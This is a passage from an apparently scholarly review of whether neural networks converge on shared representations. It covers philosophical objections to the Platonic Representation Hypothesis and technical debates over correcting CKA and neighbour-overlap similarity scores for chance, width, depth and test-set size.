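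However, most of this evidence counts only against a very strong form of universality. Huh and colleagues accept that systems with different information can't share a representation, and a bee receives information that a person doesn't. They also limit their prediction to systems that perform many tasks.

Cases where the input is the same are harder for defenders of convergence to explain. In 2015 a photograph of a dress spread across the internet because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. Bosch and colleagues also cite studies in which people represent familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones, and in which experience with reading, cars or Pokémon characters seems to create new specialized areas in the brain. They mention that people from different cultures can be subject to different visual illusions, but Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued in 2025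 that culture doesn't explain the best-known case, the Müller-Lyer illusion.

Artificial networks also differ systematically from people. Many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape, so when a picture combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, people tend to answer "cat" and these networks "elephant". Bosch and colleagues add that better performance doesn't always make a network more like the brain, and that networks usually fail to capture some of the brain activity that people share. Missing information can't explain these differences, because the people and the networks are given the same pictures.

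A defender of convergence can still reply that such differences will shrink with more capacity and broader data. Bosch and colleagues doubt this, and think a bee with a bigger brain and more data would not acquire human representations. Their example doesn't fully answer the reply, because the bee would still have only a bee's tasks.

They also consider a giant network that combines every Umwelt. They predict that it would need some way to select the information relevant to a particular animal, and that only parts of it would model that animal well. They may well be right, but they concede a good deal, because two such networks would match each other, as Huh and colleagues predict, if both combined all the Umwelten in the same way.

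The hypothesis has its own weakness, because it can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can attribute a match to overlapping constraints and a mismatch to a lack of overlap. Photoreceptors, for example, evolved independently several times, and Bosch and colleagues attribute this to constraints that overlap at a deeper level. They also accept that some representations may be universal. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, and it is hard to name the constraint these senses share without mentioning that the world contains solid obstacles. The two views then differ only in how common and important universal representations are, which is how Bosch and colleagues describe the dispute.

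To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would have to specify the constraints before they measure the similarity. Bosch and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which researchers vary the designs, data, objectives and even bodies of artificial systems to find out which ones cluster with people and which with mice. They argue that most comparisons so far have used photographs taken by people, categories named by people and designs partly inspired by the human brain. They accept the measured similarity but think it comes from this narrow sample, not from a single best representation.

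### A snapshot of human practice

*Reality and Practice* accepts the convergence results and the use of kernels to measure them. But it argues that the mathematics does not require a Platonic interpretation, because kernels and co-occurrence statistics describe only relations.

*Reality and Practice* draws its alternative from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He observed that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common but resemble one another in overlapping ways, as family members do. On this view, categories are useful compressions held together by such resemblances. The view also holds that pictures and words match because people use them together in their activities, "under physical constraint", and that the shared geometry reflects a changing practice at one moment.

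In photographs and texts from 1980, telephones tend to appear with cords and desks, while today they appear with cameras and maps. A vision model and a language model trained on material from 1980 could learn matching representations, and so could two models trained on current material. But "telephone" would have different neighbours in the two pairs, because the co-occurrence frequencies in the PMI formula have changed. The formula gives no basis for calling either pair more correct.

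Huh and colleagues can accept this, since their hypothesis doesn't need an ideal telephone. They could also reply more ambitiously that the physical world constrains human practice. People changed what telephones are for, but waves will leave sand on beaches whatever people's customs are. The parts of the geometry that stay the same while practices change may therefore reflect the world's structure. Researchers could look for these parts by comparing networks trained on texts from different periods.

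The relational character of the mathematics also doesn't count against realism, since structural realists think science discovers relations. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, contrasts their view with structural idealism, which holds that people impose structures on experience to organize and predict it. A kernel is compatible with both views. Culcu classified three of five machine-learning papers as idealist and none as realist, but this is weak evidence in this dispute because only one coder classified the papers and none of them is about convergence.

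### Shared structure without a fundamental level

Ramidi and Scharp agree that the evidence doesn't support a Platonic reading, but they give the world a larger part in their explanation. They separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

1. Representations of different kinds of data share a structure.
2. The amount of shared structure is growing.
3. The shared structure represents the world accurately.
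4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

They defend the first claim, which they call the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, and reject the last. They take no position on accuracy. They find considerable evidence that shared structure is growing, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

Besides citing fictional things such as dragons, pluralists object that many ordinary descriptions are partly about the people who use them. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and warm to the cooled one. Some statements also depend on a choice of units. A rise from 5 to 10 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 41 to 50. Networks could therefore represent "hot" or "twice as hot" in the same way without representing anything fundamental.

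One of their objections uses the word "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In their version, something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds first seen after 2050 to be green. We can't justify this by saying that "green" is simpler, because which word is simpler depends on the vocabulary we start with. If we start with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", which swaps the colours, then "green" has the more complicated definition.

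Ramidi and Scharp use this to argue that our familiar categories may not be the fundamental ones. Past data fit "green" and "grue" equally well, so if two networks both generalize to green, a bias they share must have contributed to the convergence. Huh and colleagues include a bias toward simplicity among their causes of convergence, but they would need to explain why what is simple for a network should also be true of the world.

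Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to the way people experience the world. Someone who describes a hiking trip will probably use the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping", because these things occur together on hikes. Photographs of hikes show the same things together. Patterns in the world thus cause patterns in experience, which cause patterns in texts and pictures.

This is close to the common cause that Huh and colleagues propose, with human experience as an intermediate step. To find out how much that step matters, Ramidi and Scharp suggest using simulated worlds in which researchers know the underlying factors and can generate images, sounds and descriptions from them. They also suggest comparing data from different cultures and recordings from the brains of other species. They disagree with Huh and colleagues mainly about the conclusion, so a large part of the hypothesis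 could still be true even if their critique is right.

### Dogs, horses and what a state represents

Even perfect agreement between two networks would not settle what their representations are about. Their causes would not settle it either, because a state that represents whatever causes it can never be mistaken. Suppose an internal state, in a brain or a network, occurs whenever a dog is in view, and one dark evening a horse causes it too. We want to say that the state represents dogs and was mistaken that evening. But if it represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so it was correct that evening too.

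The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because of the "or". A theory that explains content by causes or correlations alone can't explain how a representation could be wrong. It also can't explain why the representation is about the dog rather than another link in the causal chain, such as the light the dog reflects or the pattern that light makes on the retina.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the problem to convergence. A kernel records how a network's states vary with its inputs. If two networks both group dim photographs of horses with photographs of dogs, their kernels may match perfectly. Both networks could be representing dogs and making the same error, or representing a broader category and making no error, and the match doesn't show which.

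One influential solution, from Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, is that a state represents what evolution selected it to indicate. If the state helped an animal's ancestors respond to dogs, it represents dogs, so it is wrong when a horse triggers it. Donald Davidson imagined a difficult case for this theory, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" has no evolutionary history, so his states would seem to represent nothing, although he behaves just as the person would. The same problem seems to arise for neural networks, which didn't evolve either.

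Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's answer that functions can also come from learning. As Swampman acts, receives feedback and settles into behaviour that works, his states begin to acquire content. Their content also depends on how later parts of the system use them. This gives a fairly clear result for an image classifier. If training corrected the network whenever it labelled a horse "dog", putting a horse in the dog category is an error. The result is less clear for a language model, because its basic training corrects its predictions about text and never directly involves a dog.

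Landau and Keren also connect the disjunction problem with Gröger and colleagues' finding that chance inflates similarity scores in large networks, but the two problems are separate. The resemblance between a horse in dim light and a dog is not due to chance, so the correlation between such horses and the state that responds to dogs would remain after any correction for chance, and it would still be unclear what the state represents.

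Defenders of convergence can avoid saying what an individual state stands for by reading the hypothesis as a claim that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Landau and Keren acknowledge that this reading is possible.

A bolder reply is that relations narrow down content. A single state may be ambiguous between dogs and horses seen in dim light, but its position relative to leashes, kennels, saddles and stables makes it much less ambiguous. Schnaus and colleagues partly succeeded in matching pictures to words using kernels alone, which shows that relations carry some of this information. But this only helps identify which state goes with dogs, and doesn't provide a standard by which that state could be wrong. Landau and Keren accept the similarity and leave its cause largely open, but they are right that a kernel alone can't establish what networks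 represent.

### Who uses the representation?

If content depends on use, it matters who the user is. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation" that people often confuse. Neuroscientists and AI researchers usually mean a pattern of activity that affects behaviour or helps to achieve a goal, and the user in this functional sense is the rest of the system. Philosophers of science usually mean a relation between a model and a target outside it, with scientists as the users.

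Even within a system, a state can be available without being used. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses of representation: information that is present, information the system can use, and information it does use. A rat's brain might carry detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls, for example, without using it to find food. Researchers can apply similarity measures to any layer, regardless of what later layers do with it, so these measures require only that information is present.

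To illustrate what this leaves out, Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first the wearer reaches left for objects on the right, so the visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, even though it has as much information as anyone else's. A comparison of distances would also miss the error, because flipping a scene doesn't change the distances within it. Baker and colleagues conclude only that different levels suit different questions, not that information is the wrong level to study.

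Duede argues that deep networks represent the systems scientists use them to study, because people interpret the networks' inputs and outputs as states of those systems. For instance, a network might take in an athlete's height and weight and output their points per game. But he finds no good reason to believe that the layers in between correspond to particular parts of the system.

One of his examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a compound from its elements. The researchers who studied it found that its first layer grouped elements roughly as the periodic table does, and concluded that it had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they assume what they should establish. Similarly, a classifier can recognize an eagle from the blurred background that is common in wildlife photographs, though we may suppose that it relies on the beak.

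Duede groups deep networks with highly idealized models. Physicists have modelled fluids with imaginary particles on a grid. These models reproduce the large-scale flow, although a real fluid has no grid. Similarly, a network may predict well even if its parts don't correspond to parts of the world.

One of his reasons is that any change to training, even repeating it, alters what every unit contributes, so a unit's content would be arbitrary. The convergence results weaken this argument. If repeated training leads to nearly the same kernel, the arrangement of the inputs isn't arbitrary, even if each unit's role is. But a stable arrangement need not correspond to the target, so his main question remains unanswered.

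Training a neural network is one activity in a practice, in the sense used by pluralists such as Chang, that also includes collecting data, choosing an objective and deciding which results count as good. Training isn't a practice by itself, because a practice serves certain aims and an algorithm that adjusts weights has no aims of its own.

Developers at different companies gather much of the same web data, train networks to predict missing parts of it and compete on the same benchmarks. Pluralists should expect such similar practices to produce matching networks, so the match is not evidence against pluralism. Testing pluralism requires comparing networks from practices with different aims. In the example of the island birds, a network trained to predict where a gene will spread should place the West birds close to the North birds, while one trained to predict which birds share an inherited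 enzyme should place the West birds close to the East birds.

A defender of convergence will suggest training each network on both tasks. Each would then need both groupings, and the two networks might well match. The pluralist can agree but point out that a biologist would still have to choose which grouping to use for a given problem. Whether such a network has one representation or two depends partly on how we use the word "representation", but there is a fact about whether networks from separate practices become more similar as they improve.

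### Four points that evidence can decide

The two sides make different predictions about four such matters. Bosch and colleagues explicitly predict clusters of similar systems. Most of the other predictions follow naturally from each position, and not every critic is committed to all of them.

| Point in dispute | Convergence view | Pluralist view |
|---|---|---|
| What the measures show | After correction for chance, similarity still rises with scale, and the rise extends beyond nearest neighbours | Similarity stays partial, and how much there is depends on the inputs researchers choose |
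| What causes the similarity | Networks that observe the same events match even if their data, designs and objectives have little in common | Similarity falls as the overlap in data, designs and objectives falls |
| Whether it holds across sciences | Models built for different sciences become more similar as they improve | Models cluster by practice, and the clusters need not approach one another |
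| Whether it reaches features and functions | The same features recur, and later layers use them in the same way | Features recur where tasks overlap, and similar kernels can hide different features or uses |

Results that favour the convergence view on all four points would weaken some critics' positions more than others. Stakenborg and Bosch and colleagues, who attribute the similarity to human data and shared constraints, would have to give up much of that explanation. Ramidi and Scharp could accept all these results and still deny that the shared structure is fundamental. Landau and Keren would care most about the last row, since they think content depends on function.

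Evidence that networks represent things differently would be harder to interpret, because a defender of convergence can always answer that the networks were too small or their training too narrow. Unless Huh and colleagues specify in advance how large a network must be and how varied its data and tasks must be, no persistent difference between networks could count against their hypothesis.

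## Does the measured convergence survive correction for chance and scale?

In 2026 Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity scores for chance and concluded that only the overlap of neighbourhoods still rises with scale. Three replies from the same year dispute that conclusion or its interpretation. All four studies compare similar vision and language models on captioned images, so the disagreement is mainly about measurement.

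Gröger and colleagues identified two ways a larger network can get a higher similarity score without being more similar to the network it is compared with. One comes from its width (the number of coordinates in each vector) and the other from its depth (the number of layers).

### How width raises the score

Suppose two networks are completely unrelated. For each input, one produces $d_x$ numbers and the other $d_y$, all independent of each other, with an average of zero and a variance of one. The true covariance between any coordinate of the first network and any coordinate of the second is zero. But in a sample of $n$ inputs, the measured covariance is slightly above or below zero by chance, and its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. Squares can't cancel out, so over all $d_x d_y$ pairs of coordinates they add up to

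$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

where $\lVert C\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared covariances. With 1,024 inputs and two networks of width 1,024, the sum is about 1,025, although the networks have nothing in common.

This sum is the numerator of CKA, which one can also compute from covariances instead of kernels. The denominator is the geometric mean of the corresponding sums within each network. If both networks have width $d$, each of these sums is about $d + d^2/n$. The first term comes from the variances of the $d$ coordinates, and the second from chance covariances between them. Therefore

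$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d/n}{1+d/n}.$$

The chance level of neighbour overlap, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width. The table compares the two for 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours. Its first and last rows correspond to the smallest and largest ratios of width to number of inputs in the study by Gröger and colleagues.

| Width divided by number of inputs | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of mKNN |
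|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real representations usually have a lower chance level than this, because the inputs vary much more along some directions than others. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible shufflings of the inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{n-1}.$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. If the inputs vary equally along 20 directions in a layer and not at all along the others, the layer's effective dimension is 20, however wide it is. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.04 for two layers with effective dimensions of 20 and 80, and 0.39 for two layers with effective dimensions of 200 and 800.

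Width also inflates the score of networks that do resemble each other. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which two networks share half of the variance in every coordinate. Their true CKA is 0.25, but the measured CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed. With enough random coordinates, all inputs are almost equally far apart in both networks, so the two kernels become nearly identical and carry almost no information.

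### How depth raises the score

Researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, so more layers mean more chances of a high score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons. If each comparison independently had a 5 percent chance of exceeding some threshold by luck, at least one would exceed it 99.9 percent of the time.

When two models are compared layer by layer, the highest of the many similarity scores tends to be too high by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the comparisons aren't really independent and this inflation is smaller than it would otherwise be, but it still grows with the number of layers. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers, and the highest CKA was clearly greater for the deepest models. Correcting each comparison separately didn't remove the inflation, because the highest of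 many corrected scores is also too high.

Larger models tend to be wider and deeper. Uncorrected CKA can therefore rise with model size even if the models are not becoming more similar.

### Calibration by shuffling

The correction estimates what score the same two networks would get if the images and captions didn't belong together. For a vision model and a language model, it works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score. Suppose this is a CKA of 0.60.
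2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one. Use the same shuffled order for every layer.
3. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers again, and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat the last two steps, for example 500 times, with a new order each time.
5. Combine the shuffled scores with the original one and find the value that only the top 5 percent exceed. Suppose this threshold is 0.50.
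6. Subtract the threshold from the original score and rescale the result so that a perfect match still scores 1.

If $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ the threshold, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

In the example this is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. Suppose a larger language model has a raw score of 0.70 but a threshold of 0.65. Its calibrated score is 0.05/0.35, or 0.14, so the larger model now has the lower score.

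Shuffling breaks the link between images and captions but leaves the width, depth and geometry of both networks unchanged. The method therefore doesn't need a separate formula for each measure, though it requires interchangeable inputs. If a test set contained many photographs of the same few events, for instance, researchers would have to restrict the shuffling to preserve those groups.

### What remains after calibration

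Gröger and colleagues applied this procedure to the 1,024 captioned images and the model families that Huh and colleagues had used in the original study. The 12 language models and 17 vision transformers make 204 pairs. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
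| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of vectors fits another after the best possible rotation. It is a global measure, like CKA. Gröger and colleagues computed it for only four of the vision models.

Calibration removed much of the global trend but almost none of the local one. The same pattern appeared in videos with text descriptions, where neighbour overlap rose with language model size if the video model was large enough.

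These correlations measure convergence, meaning whether similarity increases with language model size. The similarity itself was above chance for all 204 pairs, by both CKA and neighbour overlap. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure, but calibrated CKA gives little evidence that larger language models share more of it. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, so it is fair to say that the convergence "largely disappears", but not that it disappears entirely.

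Gröger and colleagues derived the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis from these results. It holds that networks converge on placing the same inputs near each other. The name refers to Aristotle's account of relations in the *Categories*. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that shared their whole geometry would also share their neighbourhoods.

The hypothesis covers only which inputs are neighbours, not how far apart they are. To test distances, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA in which similarity falls off quickly with distance, so only very close inputs count. At the narrowest setting, raw scores were near 1, but most were no higher than the scores for shuffled captions.

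That test may have been unable to detect agreement. At the narrowest setting, two inputs count as similar only if their vectors are within a few tenths of a unit of each other. If the vectors have length one, as in the original study, a photograph and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024 are typically about 0.6 apart in the vision model DINOv2, and the test gives such a pair a similarity of about two in a billion. Each input is then similar only to itself, so almost any two networks match perfectly, with or without shuffling. At wider settings, agreement exceeded chance but no longer rose clearly with model size.

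### Separating distance from scale

mKNN differs from CKA not only in being local but also in ignoring exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Junwon You and colleagues argue that Gröger and colleagues could not tell which difference was responsible for their result. They therefore compared four measures:

| | Which inputs are connected | How far apart they are as well |
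|---|---|---|
| Nearby inputs | Shared neighbours (mKNN) | Shared neighbours, weighted by agreement in distance |
| The whole test set | Shared links in a spanning tree | Shared tree links, weighted by agreement in distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the smallest possible total length of links. You can build one by adding links from shortest to longest, skipping any link between inputs that are already connected by a path. A tree for $n$ inputs has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that occur in both networks' trees.

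In the earlier example of five items on a line, model A's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car, and car to truck. Model B's tree links dog to cat, cat to wolf, wolf to truck, and truck to car. The trees share two of their four links, wolf to cat and car to truck, so the score is 0.5.

On the same 204 pairs of models, the calibrated tree score was always above chance and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. concluded that convergence extends to global structure if one ignores exact distances.

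They then gave each shared link a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its length agreed in the two networks, after putting both sets of distances on a common scale. A parameter $\tau$ (unrelated to the calibration threshold) sets how strict this is:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

For example, if a link is 10 percent longer in one network, its weight is 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\tau=0.01$. The scores fell to these shares of their unweighted values:

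| $\tau$ | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 percent | 83.0 percent |
| 0.1 | 39.2 percent | 34.9 percent |
| 0.01 | 5.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

A stricter requirement has to lower the scores, so the fall alone isn't evidence against convergence. More importantly, the rise with model size also weakened, for both neighbours and tree links. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

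The figures for neighbours are roughly what one would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by about 17 percent on average, with small differences more common than large ones. That would still be partial agreement about distance. But distances between high-dimensional vectors often vary little, so a 17 percent difference can be large compared with how much the distances to different neighbours vary.

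### How much of a tree is global?

Shi and colleagues question whether the tree score measures global structure. They prove that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal. Only the remaining links, which they call bridges, connect separate groups of neighbours.

In the example, three of the four links in each tree connect an item to its nearest neighbour. The fourth is the bridge between the animals and the vehicles, which runs from cat to car in model A and from wolf to truck in model B. The two links that the trees share are both nearest-neighbour links, so the score of 0.5 comes entirely from local structure. The bridges don't match, even though both models separate the animals from the vehicles.

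Shi and colleagues found much the same in 136 pairs of real vision and language models. Nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links that the trees shared, but they also made up about 85 percent of each tree, so a high share was almost guaranteed. The tree score was only 1.2 to 1.3 times the overlap of single nearest neighbours, which helps explain why it follows mKNN so closely.

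The bridges matched more often than expected by chance in at least 93 percent of the pairs, which is evidence of some shared structure beyond immediate neighbours. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that the overlap of bridges rises with model size, as global convergence would require.

### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that the conflicting conclusions come partly from criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. For exact agreement, the main criteria run from strongest to weakest as follows:

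1. All distances are the same in both networks.
2. All distances are the same after multiplying those of one network by a constant. CKA is then 1.
3. The distances have the same order from shortest to longest.
4. For each input, the other inputs have the same order from nearest to farthest.
5. Each input has the same $k$ nearest neighbours.

Two networks with the same order of all distances must have the same spanning tree, but having the same neighbours doesn't guarantee the same tree, or vice versa. Building a tree requires comparing distances that start from different inputs, such as dog to wolf and car to truck, and a list of each input's neighbours doesn't contain that comparison.

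The ordering explains how two networks could pass a test of neighbours and fail a test of CKA. But it applies strictly only to exact agreement, which real networks never reach. When agreement is partial, global similarity can rise without any rise in neighbour overlap. In the earlier example, moving the vehicles further away raised CKA without changing any neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues suggested that different training objectives give networks different scales of distance but preserve the order of neighbours. If so, the order of all distances might be the same in two networks, which would differ only because one stretches long distances more than the other. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting curves that predict one model's squared distances from the other's. A curve that could bend in any way but never fall explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the disagreement than a straight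 line did. Stretching therefore accounts for very little of the disagreement, and the vision and language models differ mostly in which pairs of inputs are farther apart.

### Larger test sets

The original test set may also have been too small to reveal fine differences. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,024 captioned images but looked for their nearest neighbours in much larger collections. In a small collection, a captioned photograph of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in a vision model and a language model only because there are few other cars. In a larger one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a description of the same make for the language model.

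The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and those in a language model of 3 billion parameters fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million images. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, because chance overlap is tiny in a collection that large. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score far above chance is not enough to show convergence.

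Agreement fell much less between models that take the same kind of input. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the nearest neighbour about 60 percent of the time, however large the collection was. Agreement between vision and language models still fell when new layers were chosen at each collection size, and when the captions were longer.

When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1 percent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of a million images, better language models matched the vision model more closely when the comparison used 10,000 neighbours (1 percent), but not when it used ten.

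This bears on the Aristotelian hypothesis because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1 percent of the set. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" similarity that survived calibration is agreement about broad categories, and that the local and global results of Gröger and colleagues reflect the same coarse overlap.

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison in a larger test set. They measured the effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. The table gives the typical effect of doubling the test set, calculated from the slopes they report:

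| Pair of models | Change in overlap |
|---|---|
| Same language model, trained from different random starting points | −1 percent |
| Two vision models | −14 percent |
| A vision model and a language model | −33 percent |
| Unrelated models | −50 percent |

The scores for 10 and 100 neighbours differed by no more than 4 percent when the neighbours made up the same share of the test set. These results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues. The change of scale affects every pair of models, but it lowers the overlap between vision and language models far more than the overlap between models trained on the same kind of input. At a fine scale, vision and language models do arrange the same things differently.

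### Do captions leave out too much?

Defenders of convergence could argue that the captions limit the measured similarity, since a language model can't arrange captions by a car's pose if they don't mention it. Koepke and colleagues tested this using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, with computer-generated descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions raised the similarity, but the gains stopped at roughly 100 to 250 words.

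Koepke and colleagues compared the similarity between vision and language models with the similarity between two good vision models. It reached 83 to 92 percent of that level by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent by a measure that compares the order of all distances. CKA is higher because a few broad contrasts dominate it. When they kept only the three most important directions of each representation, the agreement in the order of distances was 0.75. With all directions included, it fell to 0.55.

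Language models from different families arranged the photographs within a category in very similar ways, and vision models also closely matched one another, so the fine detail wasn't just noise. This supports the pluralist expectation that differences between systems follow a pattern. But missing information may also contribute to those differences, since even 500 words leave out much of what a photograph contains.

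Captions also complicate the measurement, because many captions can describe one image and many images can fit one caption. When Koepke and colleagues added more images for each caption, the usual overlap scores fell, partly because an image's nearest neighbours were now other images for the same caption. This fall reflects a flaw in the measure, so it isn't evidence for or against convergence. It shows how much the original score depended on a test set with exactly one caption per image.

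### Have newer models continued the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original small-scale test with 55 language models, including recent ones. They fitted a line relating the older models' performance to their similarity to DINOv2, then checked whether it predicted the newer models' similarity. For four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line did worse than predicting the newer models' average. Similarity had levelled off while performance continued to improve.

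On tests closer to what language models learn in their basic training, such as predicting text or choosing a plausible continuation, the trend partly continued, but only for neighbour overlap and not for calibrated global measures. Koepke and colleagues tested only one family of vision models, DINOv2, so the limits of those models might have capped the scores. This is less likely because the scores levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but a fair test of the hypothesis would improve the vision and language models together.

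### Why global convergence remains open

The evidence against global convergence depends on how Gröger and colleagues calibrated CKA. CKA's chance level varies between layers because their effective dimensions differ. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and took the highest score, it usually came from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best when the captions are correctly ordered.

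Consider a small and a large language model, each compared with the same vision model:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA of the best-matching layers | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance level of those layers | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Highest chance level of any layers | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Score calibrated with the chance level of the best-matching layers | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Score calibrated with the highest chance level | 0.38 | 0.27 |

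The best-matching layers are more similar in the large model, even after correction for their own chance level. But the large model also has a layer with a very high effective dimension, which raises the threshold and reverses the trend. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem because its chance level is the same for all layers.

Calibrating the highest score is still a valid test of whether any layers match beyond chance. It is less suitable for comparing how strongly two models match, because a layer that isn't part of the match can lower the calibrated score.

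Shi and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice. For each of four families of language models, they computed the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level of any pair of layers. It grew at least as fast as the raw score in the three families that lost the trend, and more slowly in Pythia. Before computing any similarity scores, Shi and colleagues had correctly predicted from the features of individual models that LLaMA-1 would lose the trend. They also predicted that Pythia would lose it, but it did not.

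When they fixed the layers in advance, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. This is the best evidence that the loss of global convergence may come from the method. But one result for LLaMA-1 doesn't fit this simple explanation. They also calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score, which should avoid subtracting the chance level of the wrong layers, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88, contrary to their prediction.

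The results for fixed layers also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. The usual procedure limits extreme activations and then rescales every vector to length one. With this procedure, the BLOOMZ models showed a trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap in the middle layers. When Shi and colleagues rescaled the vectors without limiting extreme activations, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Even the local trend, which held up well after calibration, can therefore reverse when researchers omit the limit, a step that most discussions of convergence don't mention.

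Studies using a version of CKA designed to have a chance level of zero report conflicting results. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced CKA's correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed CKA's trend by no more than 0.06 in any family. Shi and colleagues measured the trend within families, while Gröger and colleagues measured it across them, but this doesn't obviously explain the difference. With 1,024 inputs, shuffled scores for a pair of layers typically differ from zero by only about 0.001, so calibration should change very little.

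Shi and colleagues also had few models to compare, with only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect trend within one family would arise by chance one time in six. Width and depth also increase with parameter count in these families, so their effects are hard to separate.

The studies agree that vision and language models are more similar than chance explains, both in their neighbourhoods and in their overall layout, and that raw CKA is not a reliable guide to whether that similarity grows. They also agree that, in the original study's model families and with the usual preparation of the vectors, better language models share more of each input's nearest 1 percent of neighbours with vision models. At finer scales the overlap is small, and Koepke and colleagues found no clear rise with capability.

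Researchers have not settled whether the overall layout also converges. To find out, they would need model families with many more sizes, in which width and depth vary separately, and they would have to choose which layers to compare and how to prepare the vectors before computing the scores. The current results are too sensitive to those choices to support a conclusion either way.

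## Is the cause a shared world, shared data or shared training?

Vision and language models share more nearest neighbours than chance explains, whether or not their global layouts converge. Huh and colleagues propose that this happens because all networks learn about the same world. The networks may also match because they learned from overlapping data, or because developers trained them in similar ways. These causes can act together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

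### When agreement is evidence

Biologists faced a similar problem with mathematical models. In 1966, Richard Levins pointed out that every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications. He recommended building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share, because "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he used three models to argue that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended this method, called robustness analysis, to measurement and perception. We have more reason to believe in a table we can see and touch than in one we can only see. Wimsatt also warned that methods can look independent when they are not.

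Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves little if all of them are false, because the shared result may follow from a false assumption they have in common. If at least one of the models is true, any result they all imply must be true.

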